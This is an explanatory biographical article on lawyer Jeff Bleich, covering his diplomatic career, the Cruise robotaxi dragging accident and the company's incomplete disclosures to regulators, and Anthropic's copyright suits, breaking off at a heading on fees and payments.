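# Jeff Bleich, former US ambassador to Australia, and his legal work at Cruise and Anthropic

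## Bleich's career and his posts at Anthropic

Jeffrey L. Bleich (born 1961) is an American lawyer and former diplomat. He was US ambassador to Australia from 2009 to 2013, chief legal officer of the robotaxi company Cruise from 2020 to 2023, and general counsel of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the AI model Claude, from August 2025 to August 2026. He then became Anthropic's international special envoy. He was a litigator for most of his career, while also spending long periods in public service and on boards.

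Bleich was Anthropic's general counsel, though some accounts call him its chief legal officer. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Taps New General Counsel Amid AI Firm's Funding Push* (2025) reported that he answered to Brian Israel, the previous general counsel, who had been promoted to chief legal officer. The titles are easy to confuse because Bleich had been chief legal officer at Cruise, and many companies have a single top lawyer and use the two titles interchangeably.

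When a company has both a general counsel and a chief legal officer, the general counsel runs the legal department, which includes hiring and supervising its lawyers, overseeing lawsuits and contracts, and choosing outside firms. The chief legal officer is a senior executive who advises the chief executive and the board and often oversees related work such as compliance or public policy. No statute defines how the two roles divide these duties. Israel described his new job on LinkedIn only as a "broader range of responsibilities" and said he would work with Bleich on building out the legal team, so the division at Anthropic is fairly unclear.

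US securities rules attach a duty to the higher title, chief legal officer. A lawyer for a publicly traded company who finds credible evidence of a serious legal violation must normally report it to that officer, or to whoever does the job under another name, and that person must then look into it. Anthropic was still private throughout Bleich's time as general counsel, so the rule did not yet apply to it in that way. But the rule suggests why the difference in title matters to anyone asking who was responsible for a legal decision.

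### From the Supreme Court to the White House

Bleich took his law degree at Berkeley in 1989 and spent the next three years working for judges. He clerked first for Abner Mikva, a former Democratic congressman on the federal appeals court in Washington, and then, in 1990 and 1991, for William Rehnquist, the conservative chief justice of the United States. Clerks research cases and help draft opinions, and a Supreme Court clerkship is one of the best starts an American litigator can have. Bleich then went to The Hague as legal assistant to a judge on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries had set up after the hostage crisis to settle claims between them.

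In 1992 Bleich joined the Los Angeles firm Munger, Tolles & Olson, which made him a partner three years later. He handled large civil cases and appeals, and did a good deal of media, communications and intellectual property work. His intellectual property experience was relevant to Anthropic, where copyright suits took up a large part of the legal business when he arrived. He was president of the State Bar of California in 2007 and 2008.

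Bleich entered government through a connection he made while working for Judge Mikva, when he tried to recruit a law student named Barack Obama as a clerk. Obama turned the job down, but the two later became friends, and Bleich co-chaired the national finance committee of Obama's 2008 campaign. In March 2009 he joined the White House as special counsel to the president. Some independent prosecutors are also called special counsel, but Bleich was a staff lawyer whose work included personnel questions and the confirmation of nominees. Obama nominated him as ambassador to Australia later that year.

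### Ambassador to Australia

Bleich arrived in Canberra in late November 2009, after the Senate had confirmed him by voice vote. He was a political appointee, as US ambassadors to close allies often are. Such appointees appeal to host governments because an ambassador who knows the president has access to him.

President Obama postponed a visit to Australia twice in 2010, in March to see his health care bill through Congress and in June because of the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. That June, the governing Labor Party also replaced Prime Minister Kevin Rudd with Julia Gillard, so Bleich had to work with a new government less than eight months after he arrived in the country.

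Obama visited Australia in November 2011 and used the trip to set out what his administration called the "rebalance" to Asia, a shift of American diplomatic, military and trade effort toward the Asia-Pacific as the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. On November 16 he and Gillard announced that US Marines would train in northern Australia in six-month rotations, beginning with a company of 200 to 250 and growing to 2,500. American military aircraft would also make more use of Australian airfields. The next day Obama told a special sitting of Parliament in Canberra that cuts in US defense spending would not come at the region's expense. He then flew to Darwin to speak to Australian troops and American Marines. Bleich attended the sitting and traveled to Darwin with him.

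The Marines would rotate through Australian facilities as guests rather than have their own base, a distinction that mattered in Australian politics. China's foreign ministry questioned whether expanding military alliances was appropriate. About 200 Marines arrived in April 2012. The force was still roughly that size when Bleich left in September 2013, and it did not reach 2,500 until 2019.

It is hard to say how much of this was Bleich's doing. An ambassador runs the embassy, carries messages between the two governments and advises Washington on what the host country will accept. The White House and the Pentagon decided to send the Marines, and Gillard's government agreed to host them.

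The defense trade treaty is closer to his later work because it concerned who may receive American technology and on what terms. US law normally requires a license for each export of military equipment or technical data, even to an ally. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister John Howard signed the treaty in 2007 to lift that requirement for some trade between the two countries. It created an "approved community" of government bodies and vetted companies in both countries. Members could pass eligible items to one another without individual licenses if the items served agreed purposes, such as joint operations or research.

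The treaty was still unratified when Bleich became ambassador. The US Senate consented to it in September 2010. Australia then had to write its own new export controls. Its universities objected that the bill could restrict ordinary research, since it covered sharing technical knowledge as well as shipping goods. Parliament passed the law in late 2012 with a transition period, and the treaty took effect in May 2013, four months before Bleich left. The treaty excluded many sensitive technologies, and companies made limited use of it. In 2024 the United States introduced a broader exemption for Australia and Britain.

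At their annual meeting of foreign and defense ministers in San Francisco in September 2011, the United States and Australia agreed to consult under the ANZUS treaty, the 1951 pact on which their alliance rests, if a cyber attack threatened the security of either country. The agreement commits them to confer and decide on a response, but not to retaliate.

The space agreements covered both military and civil work. In 2010 the two countries agreed to track satellites and debris together, and in 2012 they agreed to move an American space-surveillance radar from Antigua to Western Australia, which gave the US network a better view from the southern hemisphere. Under a civil agreement, the tracking station at Tidbinbilla, outside Canberra, followed the descent of NASA's Curiosity rover to Mars in August 2012.

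The State Department gave Bleich the Sue Cobb award, its top honor for an ambassador from outside the career service, according to the American Law Institute's *Jeffrey L. Bleich*. In 2018 Flinders University in Adelaide named a research center after him. The center first focused on the US alliance in digital technology and security, and now focuses on democracy and disruptive technologies. Bleich's connection with technology policy therefore predates his work at Cruise and Anthropic, and much of it is tied to Australia.

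### Private practice, PG&E and court appointments

Bleich returned to Munger, Tolles & Olson, then moved in 2016 to Dentons, a large international law firm, where he turned to cyber security, trade and international disputes. Market Index's *Jeffrey Bleich* also lists him as chief executive of Dentons Diplomatic Solutions. He ran for lieutenant governor of California in 2018 and lost in the primary.

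In April 2019, before he went to Cruise, Bleich joined the board of PG&E, the northern California power company, with a group of new directors. PG&E had filed for bankruptcy that January because of its liability for wildfires in 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which destroyed the town of Paradise. Until May 2020, Bleich chaired the board of the utility itself, Pacific Gas and Electric Company, which is separate from the parent corporation's board. While he was chair, PG&E agreed to a $13.5 billion settlement with fire victims and agreed to plead guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

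Bleich also held neutral roles in federal court, serving as a special master and court-appointed mediator, according to Stanford Law School's *Hon. Jeffrey Bleich*. A special master is an outsider whom a judge appoints to handle part of a case, often disputes over evidence. Bleich did this in a price-fixing case that combined suits from several districts. A mediator tries to bring the sides to a settlement but has no power to decide anything.

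His best-known mediation was the Facebook biometrics case, which ended in a $650 million settlement. Illinois users had sued over the company's use of facial recognition on their photographs. They sued under a state law that sets damages for each violation, so plaintiffs don't have to prove their losses. In a large class action, the total can exceed what a company would risk at trial. The copyright suits against Anthropic put the same kind of pressure on it to settle.

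Bleich became Cruise's chief legal officer in 2020, and the company dismissed him in December 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. He spent 2024 and 2025 as a visiting scholar at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences.

### General counsel of Anthropic

Anthropic confirmed the hire on August 22, 2025, while it was in talks to raise $10 billion. Law360's *AI Startup Anthropic Picks Legal Legend As GC* introduced Bleich as a much-honored California attorney. That November, he appeared as general counsel on the podcast *Scaling Laws* with the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (Frazier and Bleich, 2025). Their discussion included how his work on autonomous vehicles had prepared him for the legal uncertainties of AI.

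Anthropic's legal department was already growing when Bleich took it over, so he can't be credited with all of its growth. Mehta (2026), in *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era*, interviewed Aparna Sridhar, a deputy general counsel who had joined from Google about two years earlier, when Anthropic had "a handful" of in-house lawyers. By June 2026, Sridhar's team, which was only part of the department, had roughly a dozen members. The interview is sponsored content by a lawyer whose firm represents Anthropic, and its tone is friendly throughout.

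Sridhar told Mehta that Anthropic is open to regulation even where it might bring the company more compliance work or a greater risk of enforcement, and that its lawyers have become more comfortable proposing policy instead of only reacting to it. When hiring, Sridhar looks for an "appropriate openness to weirdness", meaning a willingness to ask whether a step serves the company's mission even if a conventional company would not take it.

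The largest government dispute of Bleich's year tested that attitude. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets officials exclude its products from defense contracts. Anthropic went to court and got conflicting rulings. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On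 October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and in mid-November the ruling still stood. A general counsel would ordinarily work on such a case, but that doesn't show what Bleich did, and he had left the post before the September ruling.

Olivier Alais, a technology and human rights fellow at Harvard, sees the affair as part of a wider shift he calls "governance by procurement," in which contracts between governments and technology companies now determine what AI may do in war and surveillance, with little public accountability. If Alais is right, the contract terms that a company's lawyers negotiate and defend partly serve as public policy.

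A separate dispute concerned exports. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration barred people who were not US nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended access to the models. The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Trump has since softened his public stance. iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat* reported that he praised the company for responding "responsibly", though the Pentagon's designation remained in litigation that autumn.

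### International special envoy

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced Bleich as general counsel with Elena Leichty, who had been an associate general counsel there since 2023. Bleich became international special envoy, according to Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*. Governments give that title to someone they send on a particular task, rather than to a resident ambassador, and it is unusual at a company. Law360's *Anthropic Appoints New General Counsel* describes the role as "coordinating with international governments". It is unclear which governments this means or what authority Bleich has to commit the company.

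The same month, Anthropic hired a much more senior diplomat, Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, as its first chief global affairs officer. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was put in charge of policy, "strategic international engagement" and government relationships worldwide. He gave up a seat on the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the job. He reports to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*. Internazionale's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (2026) adds that his job includes finding common ground with the Trump administration.

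Bleich probably reports to Cuéllar, since an envoy to foreign governments would fit naturally under him. But Anthropic's announcement of Cuéllar's appointment does not mention Bleich, who could instead report directly to Amodei or to Israel. Bleich and Cuéllar both worked in Obama's White House, and Cuéllar once directed the Stanford center where Bleich was a visiting scholar.

The best recent evidence of who is chief legal officer is indirect. The cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 to sell shares to the public, names four people at Anthropic who should receive copies, in this order: Israel, Leichty, Patrick Ekeruo and Scott Booth. The list gives no titles, but its order is what one would expect if Israel were still chief legal officer with Leichty as general counsel under him, the arrangement in which Bleich had worked.

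## The 2023 Cruise accident and the inquiry into the company's response

Kyle Vogt and Dan Kan founded Cruise in San Francisco in 2013 to build self-driving cars, and General Motors bought a majority stake three years later. GM put more than $10 billion into the company over eight years, according to *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup* (Mathews, 2024). Cruise's main product was a robotaxi service that let passengers hail driverless cars through an app.

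When Bleich started as chief legal officer in May 2020, Cruise had working cars but lacked the approvals to run them as a business. He took over the legal and compliance teams, and Edwards (2020), in *Cruise hires top California lawyer as it gears up for regulatory push*, expected much of his work to be persuading regulators. California required two approvals. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether they may carry paying passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency above both, sets vehicle safety standards and can force recalls. On joining, Bleich called his new colleagues "unrivalled in their focus on safety, accountability, and trust" in a statement published in Global Legal Post's *Around the house*.

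After receiving the approvals, Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Honoree*, an admiring award profile, credits Bleich's team with winning both California permits and Bleich himself with helping to develop the company's safety management system. His role seems to have grown. A VerdeXchange biography also lists him as chief risk officer, and Engadget's *Cruise dismisses nine executives following its robotaxi accident probe* gives his title in late 2023 as chief legal and policy officer. But Cruise had a separate senior vice president for government affairs, David Estrada, so it isn't clear where Bleich's responsibility for regulators ended.

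### The accident

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman was crossing Fifth Street against the signal at Market Street in downtown San Francisco. She had passed the lane of an approaching Cruise robotaxi and paused in the next one when the driver of a Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour. The impact threw her back in front of the robotaxi, which had no passengers. It started braking a quarter of a second before contact, too late to slow down much, and hit her at nearly 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Then it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour. The Nissan driver fled.

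The second movement was a pullover maneuver, an automatic move to the roadside that Cruise had programmed for less serious collisions. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, explained the error in an appendix to the Quinn Emanuel report, the law firm's account of what Cruise told regulators. Cruise (2024) filed the report with the CPUC that January. Just before impact, the car's laser sensors could pick up only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car. It registered a side collision instead of a frontal one, which would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not recognize this because of an error in its digital map. The car stopped after 20 feet because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software registered as a fault. Otherwise, it could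 have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an attentive one would have felt the impact and found out what had happened before driving on. Cruise's staff spent the night working on the company's defense for the collision, which was a good one, but the company had no defense for dragging her.

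### What Cruise told officials on October 3

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise knew this was wrong because the robotaxi had sent a 14-second video within minutes, which showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the robotaxi dragged her. Senior staff met in an online "war room" and focused on correcting the story. The press statement they issued at 12:53 a.m. did not mention the pullover maneuver, which its drafters did not yet know about. At 1:06 a.m. Vogt, then chief executive, sent Estrada and Bleich a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman.

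Evidence of the dragging was already reaching the company. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street, and the pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. A complete 45-second video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28. At 3:45, Matt Wood, an engineer, worked out from other data that the car had kept moving for one or two car lengths. He posted this in the war room's Slack channel, where 77 employees were present, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath.

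More than 100 people joined a 6:00 a.m. crisis meeting where staff discussed the dragging, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to change the press statement. Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact, though senior members of the team knew by then that it had not.

Cruise planned to play the full video for officials and answer their questions. Before the 10:30 a.m. meeting with NHTSA, Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel who worked under Bleich, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" and warned colleagues that they would have to explain it. Wood had an answer ready, but he was playing the video from home over a poor connection, and it froze or went blank. Nobody from NHTSA or Cruise brought up the movement. Cruise sent the agency the full video at 1:40 p.m.

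The DMV meeting followed at 11:30. Bleich, Estrada and the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, met in Cruise's offices, and the others joined by video. DMV officials later said that the footage they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present recalled playing all of it, but one agreed with the DMV, and a forensic check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Both sides agree that nobody from Cruise told the officials in words that the car had dragged a woman along the street. Minutes after the meeting, Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had noticed the car moving after it ran over the pedestrian.

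At 3:30 p.m. the city's transit, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions and soon asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff said yes. So officials could learn the facts from the video when it played properly, but the staff had said nothing at the earlier meetings, even though they knew it had not played properly there.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. It asked Cruise for footage on October 10 and got the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had not disclosed the pullover maneuver. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change their software.

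### The Quinn Emanuel inquiry

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The firm's lawyers interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents, including emails and Slack messages. They did not interview any regulators, so for the disputed DMV meeting they could compare the recollections of Cruise's people only with the DMV's written order.

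The investigators blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. No one person had been in charge of the response. Different employees went to different meetings with officials, some without having seen the full video, and senior leaders never brought the teams together afterwards to compare the officials' questions.

The most serious question was whether anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and the lawyers concluded that the evidence so far did not establish this. Their best argument is that Cruise sent the full video to NHTSA within hours and played it to city officials the same afternoon. A company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to have shown it to agencies that talk to the DMV. Bleich had made much the same point on Slack on the day of the suspension.

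That is a good argument against a company-wide plan to conceal the dragging, but it does less to explain why particular people kept quiet once they saw that officials had missed it. Several interviewees had heard that a colleague was relieved after the DMV meeting because nobody had asked. Quinn Emanuel answered that relief afterwards does not prove an intention to deceive beforehand. That is true, but Cruise could still have called officials later that day.

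Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised other doubts in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024). He pointed out that Quinn Emanuel represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. He also thought Cruise's worst conduct was toward the press. Cruise gave reporters an incomplete account and then decided not to correct it, which Smith considered intentional. Quinn Emanuel's finding about intent concerns regulators, so it doesn't clear Cruise of this.

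### How the written reports left out the dragging

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving within a day, and to update the report after 10 days and again after 30. Companies are asked to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise's legal department, which Bleich ran, handled these reports.

A paralegal drafted the first report on October 3 without knowing about the dragging. He sent the draft for approval to Fenrick, to his supervisor Andrew Rubenstein and to a communications director. Fenrick and Rubenstein knew about the dragging because they had been preparing for or attending the NHTSA meeting that morning. The reviewers made small changes, such as saying that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman in front of the robotaxi instead of "launched" her, and cutting a line about the robotaxi being undamaged. None of them discussed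 adding the pullover maneuver. Some employees later said they thought the form covered only the collision itself. The employee who had set up the reporting system disagreed, but he was on vacation that week. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers also disagreed, and the form's wording clearly supports their reading.

The error in the 10-day report was simpler. Cruise let the paralegal decide alone whether anything needed updating, and he had to consult a lawyer only if he thought it did. He asked colleagues on Slack for any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought he meant there were no updates at all, checked the incident database and filed the report, stating that there were none. By then *Forbes* had already published a local politician's claim that the car had dragged her 20 feet.

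Bleich had seen neither report before Cruise filed it. After talking to GM around the end of October, he requested a copy of the first and asked whether any later report or briefing had mentioned the second movement. He then pressed Cruise to file its 30-day report early and include the movement. On November 1 he wrote that the most important thing was "to be complete and accurate in our reporting of this event". Rubenstein resisted because Cruise was about to describe the dragging in its recall filing anyway. Bleich insisted, GM pushed again, and on November 3 Cruise filed a report stating that the car had pulled the woman forward.

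Bleich deserves some credit for that, though GM started the push. It also came late. Vogt had already described the dragging in a public blog post on October 24, so Cruise revealed nothing new when it corrected its federal filing in November.

### Bleich's own part

Bleich told Quinn Emanuel that he did not know about the dragging before or during the DMV meeting, where he watched the officials' faces more than the screen. He remembered learning of it around noon. The lawyers presented his lack of knowledge as his own claim in one place but as fact in their conclusions, where they counted it as a failure of leadership.

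Bleich had joined the war room during the night, and by 11:30 Wood's message had been in its Slack channel for almost eight hours. At 8:17 that morning, Estrada had proposed showing the DMV the four-second clip first and then the full video. Bleich had agreed, apparently without having watched the full video. He then skipped the 20-minute preparatory meeting, although he was about to meet the agency's director.

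His conduct after noon is harder to excuse. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the people who learned the facts that day should have corrected the regulators' false impression. Bleich had just spent half an hour with Gordon and could have called him. He may have assumed that Gordon had seen everything, since he later told colleagues that "we showed them the full video". But he said he couldn't remember whether the video he had sat through included the dragging.

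Bleich did not take charge in the following days either. He had emailed NHTSA's senior officials about the accident on the morning of October 3. On October 12 a colleague warned him that the agency was about to open a formal investigation. Neither he nor Estrada attended the meeting about it the next day. Employees suggested a small group to keep tracking the accident after Vogt and his chief operating officer, Gil West, closed the war room. Bleich liked the idea, but nobody set one up. On October 16 another colleague told him that DMV officials were complaining about the first briefing.

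After the suspension, Vogt, West and Bleich exchanged messages to work out who had told the regulators what. Bleich wrote that he had been asking for basic information and getting incomplete answers, and that he could not tell whether the omissions were deliberate. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers took these messages as evidence that the three leaders had not been "actively engaged in the regulatory response" to the company's worst accident.

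Bleich looks better in a separate exchange with Estrada on the day of the suspension. Estrada wanted to fight the DMV's account, which he thought Cruise could prove false. Bleich told him this would be hard to win because the DMV and the highway patrol had credibility and people would not take the word of Cruise's employees. He proposed that an outside firm review the sequence of events, and Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel the next day. His reason was partly tactical, since he wanted a review that outsiders would believe. Still, he was proposing an inquiry into events he had taken part in, and Quinn Emanuel ended up criticizing him. At a staff meeting on October 30, he asked employees to wait for the firm's findings and did not use an answer his lawyers had drafted in defense of the first NHTSA report.

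### The dismissals

Vogt and Kan resigned in November. On December 13 Cruise dismissed nine more executives, including Bleich, West and Estrada, according to *Cruise jettisons 9 more executives as the fallout widens* (Lynch, 2023). Cruise said that the nine had "departed" after an initial analysis of the accident and the company's response, and that "new leadership is necessary" to rebuild trust. Axios' *GM's Cruise fires key leaders amid robotaxi investigations* reports that a GM spokesperson called the decisions a necessary step toward accountability. Neither company explained what each person had done wrong, and Axios did not include a comment from Bleich.

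The Daily Journal headlined its 2023 article *Bleich fired as chief legal officer of embattled Cruise*. His job at Cruise ended in December 2023, though some profiles list him there until 2025, the year Anthropic hired him.

Quinn Emanuel finished its report on January 24, six weeks after the dismissals, but its lawyers had briefed the boards of Cruise and GM during the inquiry and advised them to examine whether the senior leaders were effective. When Cruise released the report, it accepted all the conclusions and attributed the nine departures to its "deficient response" to the accident.

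### Penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

Mathews reported that Cruise settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million. The regulators' penalties were much smaller. The CPUC had accused Cruise of withholding the full facts for 15 days and making misleading public statements. Cruise first offered $75,000 to settle and later agreed to $112,500, which the commission approved in June 2024. That September, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete crash reports and required closer reporting for at least two years.

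The criminal case ended in November 2024. Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but drop it if the company keeps to the terms. The agreement runs for three years, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The defendant was the company, not Bleich or any other employee.

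This admission is in tension with Quinn Emanuel's finding ten months earlier that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Companies negotiate the wording of such agreements and may admit more than a trial would have proved. The admission and the finding also concern somewhat different conduct. Cruise had summarized the finding as being about its oral briefings on October 3, where the frozen video offers an innocent explanation. The criminal charge concerned a written report that, according to prosecutors in Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, described the accident but left out the dragging. A bad internet connection can't explain that omission. Bleich had not reviewed the early reports, but they came from his department, under a procedure that let a paralegal file an update without any lawyer reading it.

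On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service. It moved the remaining technical work to driver-assistance features for its own cars.

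## The authors' and music publishers' copyright suits against Anthropic

When Anthropic hired Bleich in August 2025, two groups of copyright owners were already suing it. Music publishers had sued in October 2023 over song lyrics, and book authors had sued in August 2024 over books the company had copied while developing Claude. The authors' case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. The publishers' case, *Concord v. Anthropic*, continues, and the publishers have filed a second, much larger suit.

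### Fair use and statutory damages

Training a language model on a book requires copying it, which normally requires the copyright owner's permission. AI companies that lack permission rely on fair use, the US doctrine that allows some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the work's market or value. Under the first factor, a use is more likely to be fair if it is "transformative", meaning it serves a new purpose instead of substituting for the original. Judges have no formula for combining the factors, and the defendant has to prove that its use was fair.

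Judges apply the test to each use separately, so a company can copy a book lawfully for one purpose and unlawfully for another, as happened in *Bartz*.

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages instead of proving an actual loss, which for a pirated novel might be little more than its cover price. Statutory damages normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work, however many copies the infringer made. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing. Owners generally qualify only if they registered the work with the Copyright Office in time.

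### The ruling on the authors' books

The novelist Andrea Bartz and the nonfiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought the authors' case. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). In early 2021 Benjamin Mann, an Anthropic cofounder, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million more copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), and in 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup found that the company knew the books were pirated. It could have bought them, but it wanted to avoid what Dario Amodei, the chief executive, called the "legal/practice/business slog".

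Anthropic later grew uneasy about training on pirated books and in 2024 hired Tom Turvey, who had worked on Google's book-scanning project. Turvey asked major publishers about licenses but let the conversations lapse. Anthropic then spent many millions of dollars on print books, often secondhand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. The company kept the scans and the pirated files in a central library, which included books it had decided never to use for training.

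Anthropic argued that it had copied the books only for training, and that this justified the piracy. The authors answered that building a permanent library was a separate use. Alsup agreed with the authors on that point, and Anthropic lost part of the case as a result.

Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use and "spectacularly" transformative. He assumed in the authors' favor that the models had memorized their books almost word for word. But Anthropic had put filtering software between the models and the public, and the authors did not allege that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. He also rejected their complaint that Claude would help others write competing books, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well.

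Scanning the purchased books was fair use on the narrower ground that Anthropic had replaced paper copies it owned with digital ones and had not passed them on to anyone. The pirated library was not fair use, and buying a copy of the same book later did not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages, which Alsup left for a trial.

The comparison with schoolchildren is the weakest part of the ruling, since no class of children could write as many books as a language model. Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court criticized the comparison two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm, but he thought training would often be unlawful if it let a company flood the market with competing work. Because *Bartz* settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

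### Why Anthropic settled

In July 2025 Alsup certified a class, which allowed the named authors to sue on behalf of all copyright owners of qualifying books that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. To qualify, a book needed a standard identifying number and a timely copyright registration, which made its owner eligible for statutory damages. Alsup excluded the Books3 collection and the scanned books. Anthropic asked the federal appeals court to review the certification, but the parties settled before the court responded.

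Once the lawyers had removed duplicates and ineligible books, the seven million copies came to 482,460 works. The possible awards are simple multiplication:

| Amount per work | What it represents | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Normal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | The settlement, before fees | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum without willfulness | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

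Anthropic had won on training, the more important issue for its business, but that did not reduce these figures. Statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, and the piracy alone infringed all of them. Alsup's findings about what Mann and the company knew would also have helped the authors prove willfulness. In that case the $200 minimum would not have applied, and damages would realistically have started at $362 million.

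The settlement cost Anthropic about four times that minimum, but a 2 percent chance of the maximum award would have had about the same expected cost. Anthropic was trying to raise $10 billion at the time, and an award at the ordinary maximum would have exceeded that amount. A court might well have reduced such a large award, but the company would have spent years on appeals while still facing the debt.

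The authors also had reasons to settle. The appeals court could have broken up the class, a jury could have awarded the minimum, or a higher court could have found the piracy to be fair use. Even a very large verdict was a risk for them, because courts have questioned whether huge statutory awards to a class violate the defendant's right to due process. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, made this point in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). She quoted the ruling that approved the settlement of the Facebook biometrics case, which Bleich had mediated.

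### What the authors gave up

Under the settlement, the owners of the listed books give up their claims over Anthropic's past piracy and copying, including copying for training. They keep any claims about what Claude produces and about Anthropic's conduct on or after August 25, 2025. Owners of books that are not on the list give up nothing. The settlement gives Anthropic no license to train on the listed books in the future.

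Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, except any it is legally required to preserve, but it does not have to delete or retrain its models. It stated in the agreement that it had not trained any commercially released model on those two collections. That is a little hard to reconcile with Alsup's finding that it had used parts of both to train models. Both can be true if Anthropic never released those models, but Alsup had complained that the company resisted putting on record which copies it trained on.

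### The objections to the settlement

At a hearing on September 8, 2025, Alsup declined to approve the deal because the lawyers had not finished the list of books, the claim form or the plan for notifying owners. He worried that the deal would be forced on authors, and that Anthropic would pay and then face new claims for the same books. After the lawyers submitted a final list and revised procedures, Alsup added a sentence to the class definition limiting it to works on the list, and gave preliminary approval on September 25.

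Martínez-Olguín heard the remaining objections in May 2026 and approved the settlement on July 20. The court had received 54 objections or comments. Many objectors thought that $3,000 was too little when the law allows up to $150,000. She answered that they had not considered the risk of losing and getting nothing. One objector wanted the court to force a trial, and others wanted Anthropic to delete its models or credit its sources. She considered those remedies beyond the scope of the settlement.

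Others, including several Italian publishers, objected because their books were not on the list. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from this group. Martínez-Olguín ruled that they had no standing to object and that the settlement did not affect their claims. The ruling is correct but doesn't help them much, because owners who failed to register in time can usually recover only their actual losses or the infringer's profits, and few would sue over a single book for that.

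Most owners of the listed works seem to have been content. By April 2026 they had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent, while owners of only 1,802 had validly opted out by the deadline.

### Fees and payments

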